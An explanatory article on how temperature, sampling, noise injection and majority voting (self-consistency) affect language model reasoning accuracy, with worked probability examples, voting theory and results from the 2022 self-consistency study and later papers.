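# Does adding randomness to a language model's generation improve its reasoning?

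## How sampling, temperature and voting work

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a separate routine, the decoder, picks a token and adds it to the text. The decoder can always take the top-scoring token, or it can draw one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Commercial systems commonly draw at random, which is the main reason the same model can give two different answers to the same question.

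In 2022, researchers at Google sampled many answers to each question and returned the most common one. This method, which they named self-consistency, beat the usual single answer on tests of arithmetic and common sense. Some later studies add more variability by making unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, rewording the question, or adding random numbers to the model's input vectors, internal activations, weights or output scores (noise injection). Whether the extra randomness improves reasoning depends a good deal on how the answers are then used.

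### From scores to the next token

The scores, which researchers call logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. The decoder first divides every score by a number T, the temperature. It then raises the constant e to the power of each result and divides by the total, so that the outcomes are all positive and sum to one. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

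pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the top token gets 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. The same scores at other temperatures give other probabilities (rounding makes some rows sum to slightly more than one):

| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
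| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. A token that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and 1.6 times as likely at 2.

To draw a token, the computer divides the range from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, then generates a number in that range. At temperature 1, the second token's segment runs from 0.67 to 0.91, so a draw of 0.80 selects that token. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that a deterministic algorithm generates the number, so the same text results if the algorithm's starting state, the model, the prompt and the numerical environment are all fixed.

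Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of sampling one. The temperature formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0, and software usually treats "temperature 0" as greedy or nearly greedy decoding.

Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) defines top-k sampling as a draw from the k most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. In the example at temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 drops the third token and leaves probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p with p = 0.9 does the same, because the first two tokens have a combined probability of 0.91. At temperature 2, their combined probability is only 0.81, so top-p keeps all three tokens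 while top-k still keeps two.

### Reasoning paths

Each chosen token becomes part of the text the model uses to score the next one, so one unusual draw changes every later score. Such draws are likely in a long text even if they are rare at each step. If the decoder had a 99% chance of choosing the top token at each step, it would do so 200 times in a row only about 13% of the time. Mild randomness is therefore enough to make two long answers to the same question diverge.

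Those routes matter most when the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called a chain of thought. For example, a question might say that a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive, and ask how many cars are there now. A model using chain of thought writes that there were 3 cars, that 2 more arrived and that 3 + 2 = 5, before answering 5. A reasoning path is one complete sampled output of this kind, from the first reasoning token to the final answer.

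Randomness normally enters a language model's generation when the decoder draws a token from the model's scores. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a standard network does not branch at random while it computes those scores. It performs the same arithmetic whenever the tokens and numerical conditions are the same. Noise injection is the exception, because the experimenter puts random numbers into the computation itself.

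### Variation at temperature 0

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same text every time, but in deployed systems it often does not. Anthropic warns in its API documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the main cause to variation in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Batch size affects the order of addition and depends on how busy the server is, so other users' traffic can very slightly change the token scores for a request. When two tokens are nearly tied, this change can swap their ranking, and the text diverges from there.

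In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical.

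The effect on accuracy can be slight. *MemCode* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, repeated a 1,540-question test six times with GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, and the scores differed by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that a swapped token may only replace "the" with "that". It also found that reasoning models are more sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

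Deliberate sampling produces far more varied outputs than repeated runs at temperature 0. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that about 24% of GPT-4o-mini's repeated runs at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs, while at 0.7 almost every run did. The variation at temperature 0 affects only near-ties, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, whereas sampling can change an answer wherever the model is less than certain. Even the greedy score varies slightly between runs, so a gain of half a point over one greedy run is weak evidence that the added randomness had any effect.

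### Self-consistency step by step

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes the voting procedure in three steps. Its example is roughly this word problem: a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, so how much does she earn per day?

1. Prompt the model for a chain of thought. The researchers put a few worked examples before the question, so that the model writes out its steps and finishes with "The answer is" and a number.
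2. Sample several reasoning paths instead of decoding one greedily. One path may take away 3 and 4 together, leaving 9 eggs and $18. Another may take away 3, then 4, and also reach $18. A third may leave out the baking, sell 13 eggs and reach $26.
3. Set the reasoning aside, count the final answers and return the most common. Here $18 wins by two to one.

Step 3 is a majority vote in a loose sense, since the winning answer needs more votes than any other but not more than half. Two paths with quite different reasoning count as votes for the same answer if they end in the same number. The method therefore needs answers that a program can match.

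Wang and colleagues sampled 40 reasoning paths per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, usually with top-k at 40, which is less random than sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities. They expected the method to work because correct reasoning paths, even when they differ, should reach the same answer more often than mistaken ones do. Most of the later dispute is over when this hypothesis holds.

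### Four measures that can disagree

Four measures describe a batch of sampled answers. Single-sample accuracy is the share of questions that one sampled path answers correctly. Voted accuracy is the share that the majority vote answers correctly. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. It becomes usable accuracy only if there is a way to pick out the correct sample, such as a set of software tests. The agreement rate is the share of samples on one question that give the same final answer, and it can be high even when that answer is wrong.

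The table shows invented results from sampling the egg question ten times at each of three settings, with randomness increasing from top to bottom. Pass@3 is the chance that three samples picked at random from the ten include at least one correct answer.

| Ten answers (correct: $18) | Share correct | Pass@3 | Agreement rate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $26 ten times | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | wrong |
| $26 six times, $18 four times | 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.6 | wrong |
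| $18 three times, $26 twice, five other answers once each | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.3 | right |

From the top row to the middle row, the share correct and pass@3 rise and agreement falls, but the vote stays wrong. From the middle row to the bottom row, the share correct and pass@3 fall and agreement halves, but the vote becomes right because the wrong answers are more spread out. An experimenter who reported only one column could call this second change a success or a failure, depending on the column.

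Researchers sometimes measure the gap between pass@N and voted accuracy. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a paper on working out which person or thing a name refers to, subtracts voted accuracy from pass@N over the same number of samples. The difference is the share of cases where the samples included a correct answer but voting did not select it.

In real models too, a correct answer can become more probable and still fall behind a wrong one. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied Power Sampling, which does the opposite of adding randomness. It raises the probability of each whole path to a power (4 in their tests) and rescales, so that paths that were already likely become much more likely. They drew eight paths per problem and weighted the votes accordingly. In a representative case, the typical probability of a correct answer rose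 from 0.433 to 0.464. But the correct answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by 0.132 to trailing it by 0.072, because the wrong answer gained even more.

The weighted vote scored 1.8 to 18.5 percentage points lower than a plain vote in all six pairings of three models with two benchmarks, in mathematics and physics. The gap was largest for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad-style mathematics, where the plain vote scored 34.1% and the weighted vote 15.7%, lower than the 21.5% that the first sampled path scored alone. Concentrating probability on the most probable paths can therefore make a vote less accurate.

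### Three claims about randomness

"Randomness improves reasoning" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The single-answer claim is that a model does better, on average, when it draws one answer with some randomness than when it decodes greedily. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) point out in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that a model with no randomness either solves a question every time or never does. Randomness can therefore only lower accuracy on the questions that greedy decoding solves and only raise it on the rest, so the claim holds if the gains outweigh the losses. Orly and colleagues found that some of the questions greedy decoding gets wrong are fairly easy, and that a little randomness is enough to move the model away from its wrong answer.

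Sampling raises the average score only if it gains more on the questions greedy decoding gets wrong than it loses on those greedy decoding gets right. Suppose greedy decoding solves 70 questions out of 100. At some higher temperature, a single sample has a 95% chance of solving each of those 70 and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 30. The expected score is 66.5 + 3 = 69.5, slightly worse than greedy. If the chance on the other 30 were 20%, the expected score would be 72.5. Real differences are often about this small and can go in either direction. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures for 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them, and a higher temperature did in the other 36. With the shortest documents, the median gap between the best and worst temperature was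 about 2 percentage points.

The many-answers claim, that randomness helps when a vote or a checker picks from several samples, can be true even where the single-answer claim is false. In the example that scored 69.5, ten independent tries would include a correct answer to each of the 30 hard questions about 65% of the time, so a perfect checker would raise the total to nearly 90. Greedy decoding would repeat the same wrong answer ten times, leaving the checker no correct one to pick. A vote would help much less than a checker here, because a correct answer that appears in one sample out of ten wins only if the wrong answers almost never match each other. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) observes that when a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote.

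The agreement claim is that an answer is more likely to be right if it keeps turning up across randomly varied paths. A system could therefore answer when its samples agree and decline when they do not, which would reduce its coverage, the share of questions it answers, in exchange for fewer mistakes among the answers it gives. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) builds on this idea by adding random numbers to a model's last hidden layer to start several paths from a common state, then treating agreement among them as grounds for confidence. The reasoning is that an uncertain model will give different answers on different samples. However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer on every sample, as in the top row of the egg table. A method could therefore raise voted accuracy while agreement among its samples remains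 a poor guide to which answers are right.

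## When voting over random answers must help and when it must fail

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute over added randomness. If we know how likely a model is to give each possible answer to a question, we can calculate how likely a vote over any number of samples is to return each answer, without running the model. This also shows why voting sometimes lowers accuracy and what extra randomness would have to do to raise it.

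### How a random sample can beat the greedy answer

Suppose a model can take 25 reasoning paths on a question, and the first token determines which one it takes. One path has a probability of 0.20 and ends in a wrong answer. Four have a probability of 0.15 each and all end in the right answer. The other twenty have a probability of 0.01 each, and each ends in a different wrong answer. Greedy decoding always takes the 0.20 path, so it is always wrong. One random sample is right with a probability of 4 × 0.15 = 0.60.

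Greedy decoding fails here because it compares continuations one at a time, and the right answer is more likely only when the probabilities of its four continuations are added together. In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) treat an answer's probability as the sum of the probabilities of every reasoning path that ends in it.

The same arithmetic can also favor greedy decoding. If the 0.20 path were right and the four others agreed on a wrong answer, greedy decoding would always be right and a sample would be right only 20% of the time. Self-consistency relies on such questions being the less common kind.

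### Voting with two possible answers

*Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the arithmetic of voting to a 1785 theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet about majority votes on a two-way choice, such as guilty or innocent. Condorcet assumed that voters are competent (more likely to be right than wrong) and vote independently.

Suppose each of N samples is right with probability p, N is odd, and there are only two possible answers. The vote is right when more than half of the samples are, which has probability

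P(vote right) = Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than N/2

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j samples are right. With five samples and p = 0.60, the chance of exactly three right samples is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346. The chance of four is 0.259 and of five is 0.078, so the majority is right about 0.68 of the time. With p = 0.40 the same sum gives about 0.32. Voting therefore raises accuracy when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below. With eleven samples, accuracy after voting is about 0.75 for p = 0.60 and 0.25 for p = 0.40. With 101 samples, the figures are about 0.98 and 0.02.

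Voting reduces errors slowly when p is just above one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers, bounds the chance of a wrong vote by exp(−2N(p − ½)²). At p = 0.55, this bound falls below one in a thousand at about 1,400 samples.

### Voting with many possible answers

Most reasoning questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. As *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out, the two-answer formula is the worst case because it assumes that every mistake gives the same wrong answer.

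In the question with four right paths, the wrong answers are partly scattered, with one at a probability of 0.20 and the other twenty at 0.01 each. A five-sample vote is then right about 85% of the time with ties broken at random, compared with 68% if all the wrong samples gave the same answer. A single sample is right 60% of the time in both cases.

How the wrong answers are scattered can also determine whether a vote is right. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30. A vote over unlimited samples is always right if four wrong answers share the remaining 0.70 with at most 0.20 each, but always wrong if a single wrong answer has all of it. Single-sample accuracy alone therefore cannot predict the result of a vote on a question unless it is above one half on that question.

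The number of samples a vote needs depends on the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, estimates that telling the two answers apart with 95% confidence can take up to about 4/d² samples, where d is that gap. A gap of 0.2 can take up to about 100 samples, and a gap of 0.02 up to about 10,000.

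### What extra randomness can change

If the model, prompt and settings stay the same and the decoder uses new random numbers for each sample, the samples on one question are independent draws from the same probability distribution. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as the number of samples grows, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. More samples make the vote more likely to find that answer, but they cannot change which answer it is.

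Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a whole test. With unlimited samples, the accuracy of voting equals the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most probable one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof for two answers and shows that when both are equally probable, voting is right half the time for any number of samples.

Extra randomness therefore raises the limit of a vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one on some question where it was not before. Noise spread evenly across the answers cannot do this. If noise replaces the model's answer half the time with a uniform random guess from the possible answers, it halves every answer's probability and then adds the same amount to each. The ranking stays the same, but the leading answer's margin d halves. The number of samples needed grows with 1/d², so the vote needs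 about four times as many to reach the same result.

Temperature is more promising, because it preserves the ranking of tokens but not the ranking of answers. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For the question with four right paths, this gives:

| Temperature | Top path (wrong) | Four paths (right) | Twenty rare paths (wrong) |
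|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

At a temperature of 0.1, an unlimited vote returns the wrong answer. From about 0.21, the four right paths are together more likely than the top path, which is wrong, and the vote converges on the right answer. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 cuts single-sample accuracy from 0.68 to 0.39, but the unlimited vote stays right because the rare paths all end in different answers.

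That last result depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If the twenty rare paths all ended in the same wrong answer, that answer would have a probability of 0.50 at temperature 2 and would beat the right one, so the same rise in temperature would take the vote from always right to always wrong. Only experiments can show which case real questions resemble.

The kind of noise matters as well. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) studies noise injection that adds a random number to each token's score, reuses the same numbers at every step, and decodes greedily. Ordinary temperature sampling is equivalent to adding fresh random numbers from a suitable distribution at each step and then decoding greedily. The paper's example has two tokens, A and B, and two steps. The scores favour A by 0.4 at the first step and B by 0.4 at the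 second, and the right answer is AB.

With fresh noise, each step goes the right way with a probability of about 0.60, so the correct sequence, AB, has a probability of 0.36, more than any other. With fixed noise, a run whose noise strongly favours A picks A at both steps. AA and BB then have probabilities of 0.40 each and AB only 0.20, so the vote converges on a wrong answer. Neither kind of noise is better in general. If A is the better choice at both steps and AA is correct, fixed noise gives AA a probability of 0.60 and fresh noise only 0.36.

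Mixing two models is another way to change which answer is most common. *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports limiting accuracies of 90.0% and 73.0% for two open-weight models on AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and 93.3% for a weighted combination of the two. The weaker model could help because it was strong on different problems, but the gain over the better model is only one problem.

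### Mixed sets of questions

A test contains questions of varying difficulty, and voting can improve some while it ruins others. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half, and that its wrong answers to any one question all agree. Voted accuracy is then:

| Samples | Questions at 0.9 | Questions at 0.3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
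| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Five votes give 58% accuracy, below both the model's 60% average for a single answer and the 68% that the two-answer calculation gives for that average. Accuracy could rise by at most 0.1 on the easier questions but could fall by as much as 0.3 on the harder ones.

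Average accuracy can also change direction as votes are added. If the two halves of the questions have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, one sample still scores 60%, while voting scores 63% with five samples, 62% with eleven and 50% with an unlimited number. Accuracy on the 0.8 questions makes most of its gain in the first few votes, while accuracy on the 0.4 questions falls slowly and for longer. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) classifies all the curves that such mixtures can produce, and notes that in an earlier study GPT-3.5's voted accuracy rose and then fell as calls increased.

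*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether other models' work met the items on a checklist. The judge was more likely right than wrong on 80.2% of the items, and on those a seven-vote majority was correct 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, adding votes made the majority more likely to be wrong. The paper estimated each item's success probability from only nine runs, so items near one half may be in the wrong group, but the pattern matches the arithmetic of majority voting.

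Even when voting raises average accuracy, it can lower accuracy on many individual problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, voting raised a small Qwen model's average on 198 hard science problems from 34.2% to 36.9%, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of them. The average rose because large gains on a few problems outweighed smaller losses on many.

Two samples per question are enough to roughly estimate how much the success probability varies between questions. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the share of questions on which both samples are right. For three models that each score 60% on one sample, that share is 0.6² = 36% if every question has a success probability of 0.6, 40% in the mixture of 0.8 and 0.4, and 45% in the mixture of 0.9 and 0.3. At the same single-sample accuracy, a higher share means more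 variation between questions. The paper uses only the single-sample accuracy and this share to derive upper and lower limits on what voting can gain.

Voting can at most double a model's error rate. Whenever a vote is wrong, at least half of the voters must be wrong, so the voters' average error is at least half of the vote's error. Seldin (2026) proves this bound in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. A model with 90% single-sample accuracy therefore cannot score below 80% through voting. Weaker models can come close to doubling their error. If a model is right 49% of the time on every question and gives the same wrong answer to a question whenever it errs, its accuracy falls toward 0% as votes are added.

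### Errors with a shared cause

A model's samples are independent when the question is fixed, but not when it is picked at random. If the first sample is right, the question is probably one of the easier ones, so the second is more likely to be right too. The prompt and the model's training also affect every sample, and they can make all the samples fail together.

Aksu analyzes how a shared cause affects an unlimited vote when there are only two possible answers. Let S be the shared cause and p(S) the chance that a sample is right given S. The samples are independent given S, so the share of right votes converges to p(S). The vote is then right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Its error rate therefore converges to the probability that p(S) is below one half, and more samples cannot lower this floor. In the mixture of 0.9 and 0.3, p(S) is below one half for half of the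 questions, so the floor is 50%.

A second result measures how much information correlated votes carry. Write γ for the correlation between two samples' correctness, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The derivation has four steps:

1. Score each sample 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With an average success rate of p, each score has a variance of p(1 − p), which we can call σ².
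2. The variance of the sum of n scores is the n individual variances plus a covariance of γσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, or nσ² + n(n − 1)γσ².
3. The share of right votes is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the figure in step 2 divided by n², which is σ²(1 + (n − 1)γ)/n.
4. With m independent samples, the variance of the share would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n − 1)γ).

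This m is the effective sample size. As n grows, it rises toward a limit of 1/γ. When the correlation γ is 0.1, 40 samples are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 10. In the mixture of 0.9 and 0.3, γ is 0.375, so even an unlimited number of samples is equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The effective sample size measures how much the share of right votes varies, but it predicts accuracy poorly. Suppose the success probability is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half. The correlation between samples is then 0.12, so the effective sample size never exceeds about eight, however many samples are drawn. A vote over nine independent samples at the average success rate of 0.75 would be right about 95% of the time. But the actual vote's accuracy approaches 100% as samples are added, because the success probability is above one half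 on every question. Shared causes always increase the number of samples a vote needs, but they limit its eventual accuracy only if they sometimes push the success probability below one half.

Juries have the same problem. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that it is unrealistic to expect large juries to be almost certainly right, as Condorcet's theorem implies, because jurors usually rely on the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors cannot correct for it.

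Extra randomness can reduce this problem if it makes the shared cause vary from sample to sample. Suppose a question has three wordings, under which the model is right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. If an experimenter picks one wording at random and uses it for every sample, a vote over unlimited samples is right two times in three. If each sample gets its own randomly chosen wording, the samples are independent with an average success probability of 0.57, and the vote is always right. But if the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average is 0.43, and choosing a wording for each sample changes the vote from right two times in three to always wrong.

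### Pass@N and what a checker adds

Pass@N follows a much simpler rule than voted accuracy. All N samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N independent samples is correct, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N for a question with success rate p. It never falls as N grows, and it approaches 1 whenever p is above zero. A question with p = 0.3 has a pass@5 of 83%, although a vote over five samples may be right only 16% of the time. The formula applies to one question at a time. In an equal mix of questions with p = 0.9 and p = 0.3, the average pass@5 is 92%, but putting the average success rate of 0.6 into the formula would give 99%.

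Variety between samples helps pass@N under much weaker conditions than it helps a vote. Suppose one wording of a question gives a success probability of 0.5 and another gives 0.1. If we pick one wording at random and draw ten samples from it, all ten fail about 17% of the time. If we draw five samples from each wording, all ten fail about 2% of the time, because the better wording always gets five of the tries. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a general version of this result, provided that the variations do not make single samples much worse. They also prove that voting has no such guarantee, since variety can spread probability away from the right answer. On a set of math problems, their varied prompts gave no consistent gain under a majority vote.

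Pass@N becomes accuracy only if there is a way to recognise the correct sample. In Aksu's account, if a fallible checker accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, the odds that an accepted answer is right are the original odds multiplied by β/α. For example, if each sample is right with probability p = 0.3, and β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, so an accepted answer is right about 63% of the time. Even if an unlimited vote over all the samples was certain to fail on this question, an unlimited vote over the accepted answers would succeed.

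This works because the checker adds information that the vote counts do not contain, but its mistakes must be independent from one sample to the next. A checker that always approves one particular wrong answer is itself a shared cause. A checker that is better than chance can also still be too weak. With p = 0.3 and a single competing wrong answer, it must accept the right answer more than 7/3 times as often as the wrong one (β/α > 7/3) before the right answer leads among those accepted.

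Votes weighted by a checker's scores have the same limitation. Wu and colleagues show that a weighted vote converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average score, so a better checker can change the winner. But if right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0.5, a right answer with probability 0.3 has a product of 0.30 and loses to a wrong answer with probability 0.7, whose product is 0.35. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can keep a constant shortfall in this way however many samples it uses, even with an accurate checker.

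Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, tested a checker on questions where most of a group of AI agents gave a wrong answer and a minority gave the right one. A majority vote scores 0% on these questions by definition. The checker finds the steps where the agents' reasoning diverges and has a model compare the evidence on each side. It recovered the right answer to 65% of these questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and 82% on AMC competition problems. It also overturned some correct majorities, keeping 97% of them on GSM8K and 92% on AMC. Across all questions, it beat voting by about 3 percentage points on average. Like any checker that only chooses among samples, it cannot help when all of the agents are wrong.

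## Experiments on voting over sampled answers

Researchers have to sample a real model's answers and count them to learn how they are distributed, because they can't work this out from the arithmetic of voting. Wang and colleagues ran such experiments on a large scale in the 2022 paper that introduced self-consistency, and later studies have tried the method on newer models and other kinds of tasks.

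### The 2022 results

Wang and colleagues tested four models: Google's UL2 (20 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training), LaMDA (137 billion) and PaLM (540 billion), and OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion) in an earlier and a later version. For each question, they compared a majority vote over 40 sampled chains of thought with a baseline of one greedily decoded chain. They repeated the sampling ten times and averaged the scores. On the arithmetic tests, the standard deviation between runs was at most half a percentage point, so luck in the sampling explains very little of the gains.

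The table gives accuracy in percent on the school mathematics test GSM8K and two more of the paper's twelve tests. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning from general knowledge. The letter puzzle is to give the last letters of four words in order, although each worked example in the prompt had only two words.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote | Letters, greedy | Letters, vote |
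|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LaMDA | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-3, earlier | 14.6 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 61.7 | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-3, later | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 70.4 | 73.4 |
| PaLM | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 65.8 | 70.8 |

On GSM8K the stronger models gained most. Voting cut PaLM's error rate by about 41% and UL2's by about 3%. LaMDA fell in between, gaining more than 10 percentage points although its greedy accuracy was only 17.1%. Either LaMDA answered many questions correctly in more than half of its samples but not all, or its wrong answers varied so much that correct ones won with less than half the votes.

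Voting does not always help. UL2 solved none of the letter puzzles with greedy decoding, and none by voting over 40 samples. On a test that asked whether a coin still shows heads after four flips, UL2 scored 50.4% with greedy decoding and 50.5% by voting, which is what the two-answer formula predicts for a model that is guessing.

The format of the answer seems to matter too. PaLM's greedy accuracy was 79.0% on both SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but voting added 7.6 points on SVAMP and only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. One likely reason is that a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can be any number, while wrong answers to a multiple-choice question often match because there are few options. Another is that a common-sense question may depend on a fact that the model either has or lacks, in which case the samples tend to be right or wrong together.

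One of the paper's examples shows how a vote corrects a greedy mistake. A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM's greedy path left out the last 15 miles, subtracting only 20 from 60, and answered 40. One sampled path subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20 and also got 25.

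However, voting counts only the final answers and does not check the reasoning. When PaLM was asked whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous Albany in the United States, one sampled path compared two slightly wrong population figures and still reached the right answer, "no". That path counts as much as one with correct figures.

### Which part of the method did the work

A vote could give more weight to paths that the model considers more probable. Wang and colleagues tried several such rules on the same kind of samples. These are PaLM's scores on GSM8K:

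| Rule for choosing the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One greedy path | 56.5 |
| Most votes | 74.4 |
| Largest total of per-token probabilities | 74.1 |
| Largest total of whole-path probabilities | 59.9 |
| Largest average of whole-path probabilities | 56.3 |
| Largest average of per-token probabilities | 22.1 |

The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so small differences per token become large differences between paths. A 100-token path with a probability of 0.95 per token is over 200 times as probable as one with 0.90 per token. A single path can then outweigh all the others together, so that the vote just picks that path's answer. That would explain why this rule scored only 3.4 points above greedy decoding.

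The per-token probability, a kind of average over the path, was nearly the same for every path PaLM sampled, so weighting votes by it changed almost nothing. Averaging these weights over the paths that reached an answer worked very badly because it removes the count, so an answer that turned up once can beat one that turned up thirty times. Almost all of the useful information was in how many paths reached each answer. Wang and colleagues infer that the model's probabilities are poor at separating right solutions from wrong ones.

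They also tested whether the candidate answers had to come from random sampling. Beam search produces several candidates without randomness by keeping a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and extending them all. The researchers ran it with UL2 on AQuA, a set of mathematics questions.

| UL2 on AQuA | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One greedy path | 23.6 |
| One random sample | 19.7 |
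| Most probable of ten beams | 16.1 |
| Vote over ten beams | 21.2 |
| Vote over five random samples | 24.9 |
| Vote over ten random samples | 25.3 |

The researchers think voting over ten beams worked poorly because the beams tend to be near-copies of each other. A single sampled answer scored about 4 points lower than greedy decoding on the first test, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. On a second test, MultiArith, it scored 9.5%, against 10.7% for greedy decoding. These differences are small relative to the noise, but both favor greedy decoding. For UL2, randomness did not improve the accuracy of a single answer on either test, and it helped only when several answers could vote.

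Changing the prompt can also produce varied answers to vote over. For LaMDA on GSM8K, the researchers shuffled the order of the worked examples 40 times, decoded greedily each time and took a vote. This scored 19.2%, against 17.1% for one greedy answer and 27.7% for a vote over 40 sampled paths. A vote over answers from three separately written sets of examples scored 18.6%, though having only three votes gave it less chance to help. With 40 votes each, sampling every token improved LaMDA's accuracy far more than shuffling its examples.

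Voting also made up for bad prompts. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the worked examples with random ones, LaMDA's greedy accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but a vote over 40 paths with the altered examples still reached 23.4%. Voting helped PaLM even more when the prompt had no worked examples, only an instruction to reason in steps. Its accuracy rose from 43.0% to 69.2%, the largest gain on GSM8K in the paper.

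On some language tasks, a model does worse with a chain of thought than when it answers directly. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% when answering directly, 81.0% with a greedy chain of thought, and 88.4% with voting over chains of thought. The comparison favors voting a little, because there was no voting over direct answers.

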